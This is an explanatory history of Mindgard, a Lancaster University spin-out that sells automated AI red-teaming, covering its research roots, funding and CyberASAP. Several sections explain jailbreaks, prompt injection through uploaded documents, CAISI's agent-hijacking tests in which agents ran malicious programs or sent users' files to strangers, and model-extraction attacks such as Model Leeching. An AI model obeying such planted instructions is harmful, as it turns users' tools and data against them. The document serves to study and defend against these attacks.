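# Mindgard and other British university spin-outs that sell AI security red-teaming

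## What Mindgard does, and the ideas needed to follow its history

Mindgard is a company that attacks its customers' artificial intelligence (AI) systems at their request, largely by automated means, and reports the weaknesses it finds. Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University in north-west England, founded it in 2022 based on research done there, and it now operates from London and Boston. Customers get access to a software platform and, after each round of attacks, a report that lists which attempts succeeded, how often, what damage could follow and what to change.

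Mindgard appears to be a British company that has added an American base, but published descriptions of its location differ. Lancaster University's case study, *Mindgard Ltd*, places it in London, while the university's later news item, *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*, calls it a "London and Boston-based firm". raising.fi's *Mindgard's Series A Funding Success* describes it as a Boston company, and Mindgard put a Boston dateline on its own press release in August 2026 (Mindgard, 2026). Companies House, the official British register, listed its registered office in Lime Street, London, as of early 2025 (*Company Overview for MINDGARD LTD (14120558)*).

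Sources also disagree about who founded Mindgard. The company names only Garraghan. An earlier announcement from Lancaster University adds Neeraj Suri, a colleague in his school, while the investor IQ Capital names Garraghan and Steve Street, a cybersecurity entrepreneur. Only raising.fi leaves Garraghan out, and of the four sources it has the weakest connection to the company.

Mindgard is a spin-out, which the British government's *Independent review of university spin-out companies* (2023) defines as a start-up built on intellectual property from a university's research. The university usually licenses that property to the new company or holds shares in the company.

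Mindgard sells a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before a hostile party does. In automated red-teaming, software generates, sends and scores the attacks. Mindgard describes a cycle in which its platform maps the target as an intruder would, working out which models, tools and instructions it uses, then plans and runs attacks, and then suggests fixes. The company aims the platform at security and engineering teams, particularly those without their own AI specialists.

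Mindgard's *MITRE Atlas™ Adviser*, part of its product documentation, describes the report a customer receives after a test. The report includes a log of every exchange with the target, each marked as flagged or cleared under either Mindgard's default policy or a custom one. For each attack technique, it gives a success rate, the potential impact and recommended fixes. It also links each risk to public catalogues that security teams already use, such as ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's list of techniques for attacking AI systems. After a repair, the customer runs the test again to see whether the risk has fallen, and Mindgard's *Remediation Advice* describes a set-up in which the repair triggers the retest automatically. Mindgard concedes that its sorting of attempts into successes and failures "is not and cannot be 100% accurate", and lets customers correct wrong verdicts by hand.

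### The layers of a deployed AI product

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The customer sees one text box, but behind it are at least five layers, usually built by several organisations.

The central component is a language model, an AI model trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The bank probably rents it from a developer, who trained it to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime.

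The bank gives the model its own instructions, called the system prompt. In it, the bank might tell the model to discuss only banking, stay polite and never reveal one customer's affairs to another. Customers do not see the system prompt, but the model receives it as text, in the same stream as whatever the customer types.

Guardrails are separate filters that check what goes into the model or comes out of it. One might block a message that looks like an attack, and another might hold back a reply that contains a card number. Guardrails do not change the model, so it can still write a harmful answer, but a filter may catch that answer before it reaches the user.

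The fourth layer is tools and data. A chatbot that can only talk is of little use to someone asking about a missing payment, so the bank lets it look up transactions, search the help pages and read documents that customers upload. It may also be able to freeze a card or move money. A language model that can use tools to act in this way is called an agent.

The last layer is the ordinary software around the others: the web page, the login system, the database and the interfaces that connect them. It can have the same faults that websites had before chatbots existed. Mindgard argues for testing all the layers together, because attackers exploit the interactions between them as well as the model itself. This is easy to believe of the bank's chatbot, since a model that tends to follow bad instructions is far more dangerous once it can move money.

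### Where each attack strikes

A jailbreak attacks the model through an input or conversation that makes it produce what its maker trained it to refuse. In the bank's case, the attacker is a user of the chatbot who gets it to explain, say, how to launder money. The database is untouched and no other customer loses anything, but the bank has an embarrassing transcript, and the user may have learned something the model's maker wanted to withhold.

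In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model obeys it as if its user or operator had written it. For example, a fraudster might plant an instruction in a document that an innocent customer later uploads to the bank's chatbot. When the customer asks for a summary, the model also reads the instruction, which tells it to do something quite different. The fraudster can do this without opening the bank's website.

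This works because language models, unlike databases, have no way to keep instructions separate from data. David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, explained the difference in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with queries that keep the command and the user's data apart, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no such separation between the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the fraudster's sentence. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark which passages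 are data, but David C regards these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fully fix the problem.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that the model will be fooled, and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. An attacker could do almost nothing with a chatbot that reads out branch opening hours, but could steal money through one that makes transfers. He recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, and likes a rule of thumb from a public exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. He also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection rather than reduce it.

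Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, have shown what such an attack, which they call agent hijacking, can achieve. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how they extended a set of simulated workplaces, including a bank, in which an agent encounters planted instructions while working on a legitimate task. The malicious tasks they added included running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a deceptive link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three kinds of instruction.

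Several layers of the system can cause a data leak. The chatbot might reveal the bank's hidden instructions to a user, or repeat private data from the model's training. Worst for the bank, it might use its lookup tool to fetch another customer's transactions, either because of a prompt injection or because the bank gave the tool access to every account and relied on the model to withhold other customers' data. The second cause is a design mistake, and restricting the tool to the logged-in customer's account is a better fix than any amount of filtering.

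An ordinary software flaw in a chatbot may not involve the model at all. If the chatbot's web page passes an account number to the database without checking who is asking, an intruder can change the number and read someone else's statement. An intruder could also get the statement through SQL injection in a neighbouring search box.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. In data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, count both among the standard threats to AI systems. They also use "prompt injection" more loosely, for getting a model past its own safety filters, which is closer to a jailbreak. This looser usage is common enough that readers of any vendor's findings should check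 who wrote the text used in an attack and how it reached the model.

### Penetration testing, and why one attempt is not enough

Organisations hired outsiders to break into their computers long before chatbots existed. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines this practice, called penetration testing, as a way of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A vulnerability assessment only looks for potential weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester also attacks them and so learns how easy they are to exploit.

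Under the CHECK scheme, approved companies test British government systems and critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out the method. The tester and customer first agree which system, threats and kinds of test are in scope and how much time the work needs, and the customer names any component too delicate to touch. The tester then writes a strategy, which typically covers an outsider trying to get in, an insider trying to gain extra privileges, and an intruder trying to move from one machine to the next. The two sides stay in contact during the test. The tester must confirm each vulnerability wherever possible, rate its risk as high, medium, low or informational, and recommend a fix. The rating takes into account the flaw's technical severity, its effect on that particular customer, and the protections the customer already has.

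Much of this applies to the bank's chatbot. Under *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the government's guidance for its own digital services, a team must get a supplier's explicit consent before testing its software. A bank that rents its model would be wise to get the same consent from the model's supplier. The CHECK standard permits automated scanning tools, but a test that relies heavily on them without sufficiently interpreting the results fails to meet the standard. Buyers could reasonably apply the same rule to automated red-teaming.

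The idea of confirming a flaw carries over badly from conventional software to language models. An input that opens a conventional database will normally keep working until someone changes the software. A language model's output usually involves some chance, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time with nothing changed in between. Testers therefore learn little from one attempt. If an attack works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time will probably fail in a single trial, but an attacker who can make 25 attempts has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

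CAISI's staff measured the effect by running five planted tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The tasks ranged from an innocuous email to the theft and ransom of a user's files. On single attempts, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the figure rose to 80%.

If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the formula would predict near-certain success after 25 attempts. The actual figure was 80%, which suggests that the average combines some attacks that work nearly every time with others that hardly ever do. CAISI's breakdown by task also suggests this. The attack that ran a malicious program often succeeded, while the large data theft, which would have been among the most damaging, seldom did. A single success rate for a whole product is therefore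 a poor guide to risk.

The same arithmetic applies to repairs. Suppose the bank changes its chatbot's instructions, and an attack that used to work half the time now works one time in twenty. If the bank retests the attack ten times, there is about a 60% chance that every attempt will fail, and the bank may wrongly conclude that it has fixed the vulnerability.

The model in CAISI's first study is now old, but newer models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, reports on more than 400 people who made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The success rate varied sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant, so a bank choosing between them could benefit from testing them.

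### Security and safety

People who test AI systems use "security" and "safety" for different aims, but often mix them up. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by what needs protection. Security protects the system and its owner from an attacker, while safety protects people from what the system does.

The bank's chatbot can fail at security, at safety, or at both. If a competitor copies the bank's specially trained model by extraction, only security has failed, because the bank has lost something valuable but no customer is worse off. If the chatbot wrongly assures a customer in debt that she can skip a mortgage payment without penalty, she may lose her home even though nobody attacked the system, so the failure is one of safety alone. A prompt injection that makes the chatbot send a customer's savings to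 a thief is a failure of both, because an attacker has subverted the system and harmed a customer.

Lin and colleagues instead divide the field by intent, with accidents under safety and deliberate attacks under security. The two schemes mostly agree on the three cases above but differ over misuse, such as when a fraudster jailbreaks the chatbot to write convincing scam letters to strangers. Lin and colleagues would class this under security because it is deliberate. Qi and colleagues would see a security failure when the chatbot's refusal gives way and a safety failure when the letters reach their victims. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Lin and colleagues point out, counts this sort of malicious use under safety. The scheme of Qi and colleagues is more useful for following a company like Mindgard because it shows whose interests a test serves. Commercial security red-teaming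 protects the systems, data and customers of the organisation that pays for it, while safety-motivated red-teaming tests whether a model could cause or assist severe harm to anyone, including people with no connection to the bank.

The two aims also require different ways of estimating risk. Qi and colleagues note that past frequencies are a reasonable guide to accidents. If one ordinary conversation in a million goes wrong, the bank can estimate how many will go wrong next year. But an attacker who learns how to cause that failure may be able to cause it every time, so security testers look for the worst case.

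Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a jailbreak is a security failure however useful the resulting answer is, because the system is supposed to refuse. They were replying to sceptics who said that jailbreaks hardly matter, since a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. They also expected such answers to become more dangerous as models improved. Their argument justifies studying jailbreaks, but it does not show that every jailbreak is serious, and a bank still has to ask what the attacker gained.

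Mindgard's headline figure combines security and safety problems. In an August 2026 press release, the company counted more than 150 "security and safety vulnerabilities" in widely used AI products, including a flaw that let an attacker run code through the programming tool Cursor and failures of the guardrails on ChatGPT's image generator.

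## Up to 2023: Lancaster's research on attacking machine-learning models

On its website, in *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*, Mindgard describes itself as spun out of "more than a decade of pioneering AI security research" at Lancaster University. The dates of Peter Garraghan's publications suggest that this research began much later.

### From cloud failures to neural networks

Garraghan first studied the reliability of large computer systems. The earliest papers in Lancaster University's list of his publications, *Professor Peter Garraghan*, date from 2011 and are about whether cloud services keep working when some of their machines fail. In 2012 and 2013 he worked on Byzantine fault tolerance, which covers methods for keeping a system correct when some components behave arbitrarily or send false information. He then spent several years studying workloads in Google's data centres,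 the energy that failures waste, and "stragglers", the few slow tasks that hold up a large job. The university's repository, *Items where Author is "Garraghan, Peter"*, also includes a 2020 study of drying coffee with waste heat from data centres.

The first paper on attacks came out in July 2018. In it, Atif Saeed, Garraghan and colleagues described a method for attacking one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) from another over a network. A paper on attacks against industrial control networks followed in 2021. Neither paper is about attacking AI models.

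Garraghan began working on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, in 2020. This work was separate from his security research and treated deep learning as another heavy load for data centres to manage. His students Gingfung Yeung and Damian Borowiec studied how to predict the load on graphics processors and how to share the processors between training jobs. *PINCH*, by Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022), combined the security and deep-learning work. It appeared on 13 September 2022 and was the first paper on Garraghan's publication list about attacking neural networks, and the first he wrote with Neeraj Suri. A year later, *Model Leeching*, by Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), described an attack on a language model.

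This record does not support "more than a decade". In a 2024 news item, the university already credited Mindgard's product to "ten years of rigorous R&D in AI security", which would put the start at about 2014. Garraghan's papers from that year are about cloud failures, workloads, storage and the sharing of machines between customers. Even counting from the virtual-machine attack of 2018 gives only eight years by 2026.

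The list covers only work that Garraghan co-wrote, so Suri or others at Lancaster may have studied AI security earlier. Garraghan has also described his work more mildly, telling Pulse 2.0, in *Mindgard*, that he had spent over a decade exploring how AI and machine learning reshape the world, both as technologies and as threats. A fairer summary would be a decade of research on large computing systems, followed by a few years on attacking AI. He told Entrepreneur UK, in *Is AI Security the Next Frontier in Tech?*, that he founded the company in May 2022, slightly before the first of those attack papers. When he was already Mindgard's chief executive, Lancaster University gave his title as Professor in Distributed Systems.

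Mindgard also claimed in its August 2026 press release that "the world's largest AI security lab" at Lancaster underpins its work. Garraghan heads the university's SEAL Lab, and SEAL Lab's *Our Team* lists two leaders and 11 members, ten of them doctoral students. Five of the 11 describe attacking or securing AI as their main work, while others study energy use, network hardware or the cost of running agents. The field is large, and a Lancaster team found more than 9,100 sources published since 2020 in a review for the British government, described in *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research*. Checking Mindgard's claim would require head counts from rival labs, but it would be surprising if a group of 13, several of whom work on other subjects, were the largest.

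### How to copy a model by questioning it

Both Lancaster papers are about model extraction, which other researchers had studied for years. Hackett and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues with the first such attack on models behind a public interface.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example has trained its own model to sort customers' messages into complaints, fraud reports and so on, and a competitor wants a copy. The competitor first chooses queries, ideally messages similar to those the bank's model handles every day. It sends them to the model, stores each answer with its query and discards errors. It then uses the stored pairs to train its own model, which learns to give the same answers as the bank's. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers because the small model is cheaper to run. They call this distillation, and extraction of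 this kind is distillation without the owner's permission.

The competitor then has to find out how good the copy is, using queries that it kept out of the training. For *N* such queries, let *t*(*x*) be the target's answer to query *x*, *c*(*x*) the copy's answer, and *y* the correct one. Two different scores matter:

- Agreement, or fidelity, is the share of the *N* queries on which *c*(*x*) = *t*(*x*).
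- Task accuracy is the share on which *c*(*x*) = *y*.

A copy of a model can be accurate without closely matching the target's answers. Two models that are each right 75% of the time may give the same answer on as few as half of the queries if they get different ones wrong. A faithful copy also reproduces the target's mistakes, which are what an attacker wants to find.

In the last step, the competitor uses the copy to prepare attacks on the original. It can try thousands on its own computer, where the bank cannot see or limit them, and then send the bank's model only the ones that worked best. In *Model Extraction*, the American research organisation RAND compares stolen models used this way to "training ranges". The method depends on transfer, meaning that an attack which fools the copy also fools the original.

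### PINCH: one test bench for many attacks

By 2022 researchers had published many extraction attacks, but most had chosen their own models and hardware for testing, so the results were hard to compare. Hackett and colleagues built PINCH, a software framework that runs different attacks under common conditions. They combined 21 neural-network architectures (the layouts of a network's layers) with four image datasets to make 92 image classifiers as targets. They then ran three extraction attacks and one attack that uses a copied model.

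KnockOffNets, the first of the extraction attacks, follows the steps above. The attacker sends images, collects the target's labels and trains a copy. Hackett and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the target's architecture and had some knowledge of its training data. DenseNet161, an older design, was the easiest target overall:

| Images | Possible labels | Queries sent | Agreement of the DenseNet161 copy |
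|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 10,000 | 95% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR100) | 100 | 50,000 | 52% |
| Larger photographs (a subset of ImageNet) | 1,000 | 80,000 | 29% |

Extraction therefore worked very well on a toy problem and badly on a realistic one. It also worked less well on newer architectures. Copies of one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, never agreed with the original on more than 18% of images. Hackett and colleagues infer that a complex architecture can itself hinder an attacker. But they limited queries and training, and large modern networks need a great deal of both. The low scores may reflect the difficulty of training such a copy within those limits, in which case an attacker with more queries and training would do better. They also note that complex models need more queries.

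The other two extraction attacks monitor the hardware while the target model runs, and they recover the model's layout rather than its behaviour. DeepSniffer, which uses measurements from the graphics processor, reached 78% at best and failed on every model built with TensorFlow, one of the two software frameworks in the study. DeepRecon monitors a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. It identified the DenseNet family 83.5% of the time, but a DenseNet's exact depth at most 51.8% of the time.

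Finally, the team copied two small networks, one trained on digits and the other on ten celebrities' faces, and used the copies to reconstruct a typical image of each class. Digit shapes emerged after 500 queries and facial features after about 10,000. Hackett and colleagues conclude that even a partial copy makes further attacks on privacy possible. However, they tested this on networks of three and four layers, whose copies agreed with the originals 83% and 95% of the time, so the results do not show what an attacker could do with the 29% copy.

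### Model Leeching: one skill of ChatGPT for $50

Birch and colleagues tried to copy only one skill from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. The skill was picking out the phrase in a passage that answers a question about that passage. They assumed a weak attacker who could send text to the model and read its replies but knew nothing about its design or training data.

The team took its questions from SQuAD, a public set of about 100,000 questions with correct answers, compiled by Stanford researchers. After discarding errors and unusable replies, the team had 83,335 examples and used 76,130 for training and 7,205 for evaluation. The queries took 48 hours and cost $50. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600.

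They trained six small language models on these answers, and RoBERTa Large was the best copy. They scored it by exact match and F1. Exact match counts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of words in the copy's answer that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of words in the reference that appear in the copy's answer. If the copy answers "Woods Hole" and the reference is "Woods Hole Research Center", *P* is 1 and *R* is 0.5, so the answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

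| Comparison | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy against ChatGPT's answers (agreement) | 73% | 87% |
| Copy against the correct answers (accuracy) | 75% | 87% |
| ChatGPT against the correct answers (accuracy) | 74% | 87% |

The copy matched ChatGPT's accuracy at this task with a tiny fraction of its size, but it is less clear how much it had taken from ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues also trained baseline models of the same six designs on SQuAD's own answers, without using ChatGPT. The copies' exact-match agreement with ChatGPT was at most 10.49% higher than the baselines', so the RoBERTa Large baseline must have agreed with ChatGPT on at least 62% of questions. Most of the copy's 73% agreement therefore came from learning the same task as ChatGPT, and training on ChatGPT's answers added a modest amount.

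The team then used an established attack called AddSent to test whether attacks that worked on the copy also worked on ChatGPT. AddSent adds a false but plausible sentence to the passage as a decoy, so that the model takes its answer from the wrong place. Unlike a prompt injection, the decoy contains no instruction. The original attack succeeded 28% of the time against the copy and 26% against ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues generated more varied decoys and sent ChatGPT the ones that worked best on the copy. They report increases of 26% on the copy and 11% on ChatGPT. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the success rates rose to about 54% and 37%.

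So less than half of the gain carried over. Birch and colleagues attribute the loss to ChatGPT's much greater size and to its training on human feedback, which the copies lacked. A chart in the paper shows that the selected decoys also gained about 27 points against a baseline model that had never seen ChatGPT's answers. The decoys may therefore have exploited a weakness common to models that do this task, rather than one that the copy inherited from ChatGPT. Selecting decoys on the baseline and sending those to ChatGPT would have tested this, but the paper reports no such experiment. If those decoys had worked as well, an attacker could have skipped the $50 extraction.

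The university described the result more broadly in its 2023 announcement, *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs*, warning that attackers could reveal confidential information and bypass guardrails. The experiment produced wrong answers to reading questions and tested neither of those risks. Garraghan called the work "among the very first" to show weaknesses transferring between closed and open models. It was early, but Birch and colleagues cite a paper from the same year by Andy Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

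### What later research adds

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with far more capable models, and a copy that can pick a phrase out of a paragraph would capture very little of what they do. Researchers have also extended extraction to other abilities. *JudgeStealer* (2026) is about copying a language model's ability to grade other models' answers. It classes Model Leeching as functionality extraction, which imitates what a model does, rather than component extraction, which recovers its internal numbers or design. The newer functionality extraction work it cites includes LoRD, a method that Liang and colleagues designed for models trained on human feedback. Birch and colleagues thought such training had made their own attack less effective. Attacks that spy on hardware now target language models too. LLM-FIN infers which family a model on a small device belongs to, much as DeepRecon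 did for image classifiers.

Surveys of the field treat extraction as a practical threat. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) calls it cheap and highly effective, and includes Model Leeching among its examples. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate if the owner has no safeguards, such as query limits, and higher if the model's outputs are complex. Output complexity matters for current models, which write programs and carry out long tasks. The evidence indicates that narrow skills can be copied cheaply, but it gives no reason to think that $50 would buy a copy of a leading 2026 model.

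*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists formal assurance that defences work as a gap in the research. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) adds that protection against one type of attack may not stop another. For example, limiting queries to prevent copying may not stop a model from revealing private training data.

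### Which parts could become a product

The most saleable part of this research was the software for running the attacks. PINCH stores each test as a short configuration file, converts inputs into the form a given attack needs, allocates the available processors and records the results. Users can run it from a browser without writing code. Mindgard now describes it as a framework that automates model-stealing campaigns from end to end. Little of this depends on the target being an image classifier. The same design would work for automated red-teaming, with a chatbot as the target and prompts in place of images, although this similarity does not prove that Mindgard reused the code.

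A company can also sell a library of attacks. An investor at IQ Capital praised Mindgard's "ever-growing attack library" in Lancaster University's 2023 funding announcement. But competitors can read published attacks too, and PINCH showed how quickly attacks become outdated when models change, so a library's value depends on constant additions. Garraghan told Pulse 2.0 that Mindgard tracks new attack methods and adds them to its platform, along with vulnerabilities its own researchers find.

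The hardware attacks were a poor basis for a general product. DeepRecon requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the target, and a bank that rents its model from a developer has no access to that machine. The attack also became less accurate on three of the four processors Hackett and colleagues tested when they moved to a newer version of TensorFlow.

Security companies can sell model extraction, which copies a model by querying it, as a test, but mainly to organisations that own a model worth copying. The tester has to write separate queries and make a separate copy for each skill, and the test measures how closely the copy matches the original rather than finding a flaw that an engineer can fix. A bank that rents its model would learn mostly how exposed its supplier is to copying. Tests of the bank's own instructions, filters and tools would be more useful to it, but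 neither PINCH nor Model Leeching examined these.

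## 2022 to 2024: how the research became a company

Mindgard Ltd was incorporated on 20 May 2022. Companies House lists Garraghan and Suri as directors from that day. The company's first registered office was in Morecambe, next to Lancaster, according to Endole, a commercial site that summarises company filings.

Steve Street became a director almost a year later, on 15 May 2023, and the company moved its registered office to London three days after that. The filings therefore support Suri's title of founder better than Street's, although start-ups often give that title to people who join after incorporation. Both appeared on the public list of people with significant control over Mindgard, which usually means holding more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. CompTrack, another site that reproduces filings, shows that Suri left that list on 31 March 2023 and Street on 18 August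 2023. Suri left the board the same day as Street left the list, when Mindgard's first large investor joined the board, and Street left the board in October 2025. Their departures may explain why the company now names only Garraghan.

### Who owns a professor's invention

In Britain a university normally owns what its staff invent in the course of their jobs. Under the University of Hull's *university policy on spin outs*, for example, students own their inventions unless they have agreed otherwise. Student ownership mattered for Mindgard because Lancaster University credited the company's platform to "years of PhD-level research". If doctoral students owned part of the code, the university needed their agreement before the company could use it. Lancaster University's *IP Policy* (2019), which predates Mindgard, counts software and know-how as intellectual property and recognises that both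 students and employees can create it.

A spin-out usually starts when an academic tells the university's technology transfer office about a discovery that might sell. According to the *Independent review of university spin-out companies*, the office and the academic then assess the market, consider a patent, and decide whether to license the work to an existing company or form a new one. The office also checks who funded the research, because some charities and health funders must consent and expect a share of any income. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, requires neither consent nor a share. That would have simplified the process for Mindgard, which had support from one of UKRI's councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

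The university then either keeps ownership of the work and licenses it to the company on agreed terms, or assigns ownership to the company, usually in exchange for shares. SETsquared, a partnership of universities that supports start-ups, notes that a university that licenses its work to a spin-out nearly always holds shares in it too, so it can profit from both the licence and the company's growth. Founders who answered the review's survey reported that the deal took 11 months on average to complete.

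The review found that software spin-outs tend not to have patents. Lancaster had already published, or was about to publish, the methods behind PINCH and Model Leeching, so the university could probably offer the company exclusive access only to the working code, the unpublished results and the people. Lancaster's announcements do not include the terms of the deal.

The people were also the hardest part to transfer, because Garraghan kept his university post. Most universities told the review that they let academics spend around 30 days a year on outside work, but academics said that in practice they do this on top of their normal duties, often in the evenings and at weekends. Most founders either leave the university or stay and advise the company. Only a few hold both an executive and an academic job, which the review considers impractical once a company passes a certain size.

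Garraghan ran Mindgard as chief executive while working as an academic at Lancaster, and his entry at Companies House lists his occupation as "University Academic" and gives a campus address. This arrangement creates conflicts of interest, particularly early on, when it can be hard to tell the company's work from the laboratory's. If a doctoral student finds a new attack, for instance, the student needs to publish it, while the company may prefer to keep it for customers. Leaving the university is also risky, since years without publications make it hard to return. Mindgard resolved this in 2025 by hiring another chief executive, and Garraghan became its chief science officer.

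### CyberASAP and what it can take credit for

Mindgard also went through the Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP), a government scheme that teaches academics to turn cybersecurity research into products. Innovate UK Business Connect's *CyberASAP alumni take first and third place at Cyber Den* (2025) lists the company as a graduate of Year 6, which ran from spring 2022 to early 2023.

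The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the programme and hired the consultancy RSM UK to evaluate it. DSIT's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) describes two phases, the first of which has two parts:

- Phase 1A lasts six to eight weeks. Each team works out what it would sell, to whom, and why they would buy it.
- Phase 1B takes another six to eight weeks, in which the team tests those answers on possible customers.
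- In Phase 2 the team builds a proof of concept, meaning a version that works well enough to demonstrate, and presents it at a demonstration day. The organisers have gradually cut the grant for this phase from £100,000 to £60,000.

Teams must pitch to a panel, largely of volunteers from the cybersecurity industry, before they can advance. About half leave between Phase 1A and Phase 2. This is partly by design, because the panels are meant to reject weak proposals, and an academic who learns within two months that nobody wants the product has lost little. In response, RSM proposes admitting more teams at the start.

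By the end of February 2025 the programme had spent about £9.8m of its £14m budget on eight yearly cohorts. For every £1 it spent, its spin-outs had raised about £3.92 from investors, adjusted for inflation. This is money investors have put at risk, so it reflects their confidence rather than a return to the taxpayer.

RSM attributes 70% of that investment, or £2.74 per £1, to the programme. The percentage comes from a survey that asked founders whether they would have started a company anyway. Only 47 people from Years 6 to 8 answered the main questions, and according to DSIT's report, the low response weakens the evidence of cause and effect. RSM considers the new answers more reliable where they agree with earlier surveys, which had higher response rates. This agreement makes the small sample less of a problem, but founders in every survey are guessing what would have happened without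 the programme, and those who enjoyed it may be more likely to reply.

A similar estimate for a related scheme makes the 70% figure more believable for the number of companies formed. CyberASAP's pilot took its training from ICURe, a programme for researchers in all fields. The *Independent review of university spin-out companies* reports that ICURe's evaluators compared groups, adjusted for the differences between them, and estimated that 75% of the programme's spin-outs would not have existed without it.

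It is less believable as a share of the money. As RSM warns, a few companies usually attract most of the investment, so the average founder's answer may not reflect where most of the money went. Mindgard's two funding rounds up to December 2024 came to roughly £9m, and the ratio of £3.92 per £1 implies a total of about £38m for the whole programme. If RSM counted both rounds, Mindgard accounted for almost a quarter of the total, and without it the ratio would fall to about £3 per £1.

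RSM estimates that the spin-outs account for about 76 additional jobs and £8.89m a year in gross value added, a measure of what a business adds to the economy. That is about £117,000 per job, almost the same as the £116,200 average for the British cybersecurity industry, so RSM probably multiplied the number of jobs by an industry average. Young companies that depend on investors' money are likely to add less per job.

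The programme had little to do with Mindgard's founding. Its cohorts start in April or May, so Garraghan and Suri had incorporated the company by the first weeks of Year 6, long before they could have finished the training. They plainly already meant to start a business, though winning a place might have prompted them to register it.

The programme more plausibly helped Mindgard raise money. The first investors bought their shares about five months after Year 6 ended, and by then the founders should have had a tested sales pitch, a demonstration and some practice in front of investors. But they had other help. In its funding announcement, Lancaster also thanked Nvidia, Microsoft, the innovation company Plexal and two public funds that the university distributes. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of Mindgard's year on the programme, and UKTN's *Lancaster spinout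 Mindgard gets £3m for AI security tools* described the company as trying to benefit from the resulting rise in adoption. A company selling AI security in 2023 might have found investors without any training.

Emma Fadlon, a co-director of CyberASAP, cited Mindgard in May 2025 as further confirmation of the importance of such support. One company's success is weak evidence for that, because so many things could explain it. Comparing the teams CyberASAP accepted with those it narrowly turned down would provide much better evidence. The programme now rejects enough applicants to make this possible, having received around 60 applications for its ninth year.

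### £3m in 2023 and US$8m in 2024

IQ Capital, a British venture capital firm, and Lakestar, a Swiss one, invested £3m in Mindgard's seed round, the company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Legal IT Insider's *Mindgard raises £3M in seed funding from IQ Capital and Lakestar* gives the announcement date as 5 September, and UKTN's report gives the year as 2023. This matches the filings, which show that Mindgard issued 813,975 shares on 18 August 2023 at £3.765 each, for a total of £3.06m, and that IQ Capital's nominee joined the board the same day.

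Mindgard dates its seed round to 2024 on its own timeline. Either that date is wrong, or the company now calls the larger investment of December 2024 its seed round and leaves out the first one. The second explanation is quite possible, because the timeline credits the round to "top security investors" and lists no other funding for 2024.

In 2023 Garraghan warned businesses that criminals might steal their AI models and data, a risk close to the subject of his laboratory's papers on model extraction. The company said that intelligence organisations were already using its platform and that the seed money would bring it to ordinary businesses. By the end of 2024 the emphasis had moved to prompt injection and jailbreaks. IQ Capital's *Mindgard secures $8m to tackle emerging AI security risks* (2024) stresses both, and presents the product as Dynamic Application Security Testing for AI. Dynamic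 testing means probing a program while it runs instead of reading its code. This suited companies that rent their models, like the bank in the earlier examples.

The American firm .406 Ventures led the US$8m round, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security*. IQ Capital and Lakestar invested again, and Atlantic Bridge and Willowtree Investments joined them. Greg Dracon, a partner at .406, became a director on 17 December 2024, the day Mindgard issued the shares. The company planned to spend the money on research and on entering North America through Boston. It hired Dave Ganly, formerly of the communications company Twilio, to run product development, and Fergal Glynn, formerly of the security company Next DLP, to run marketing.

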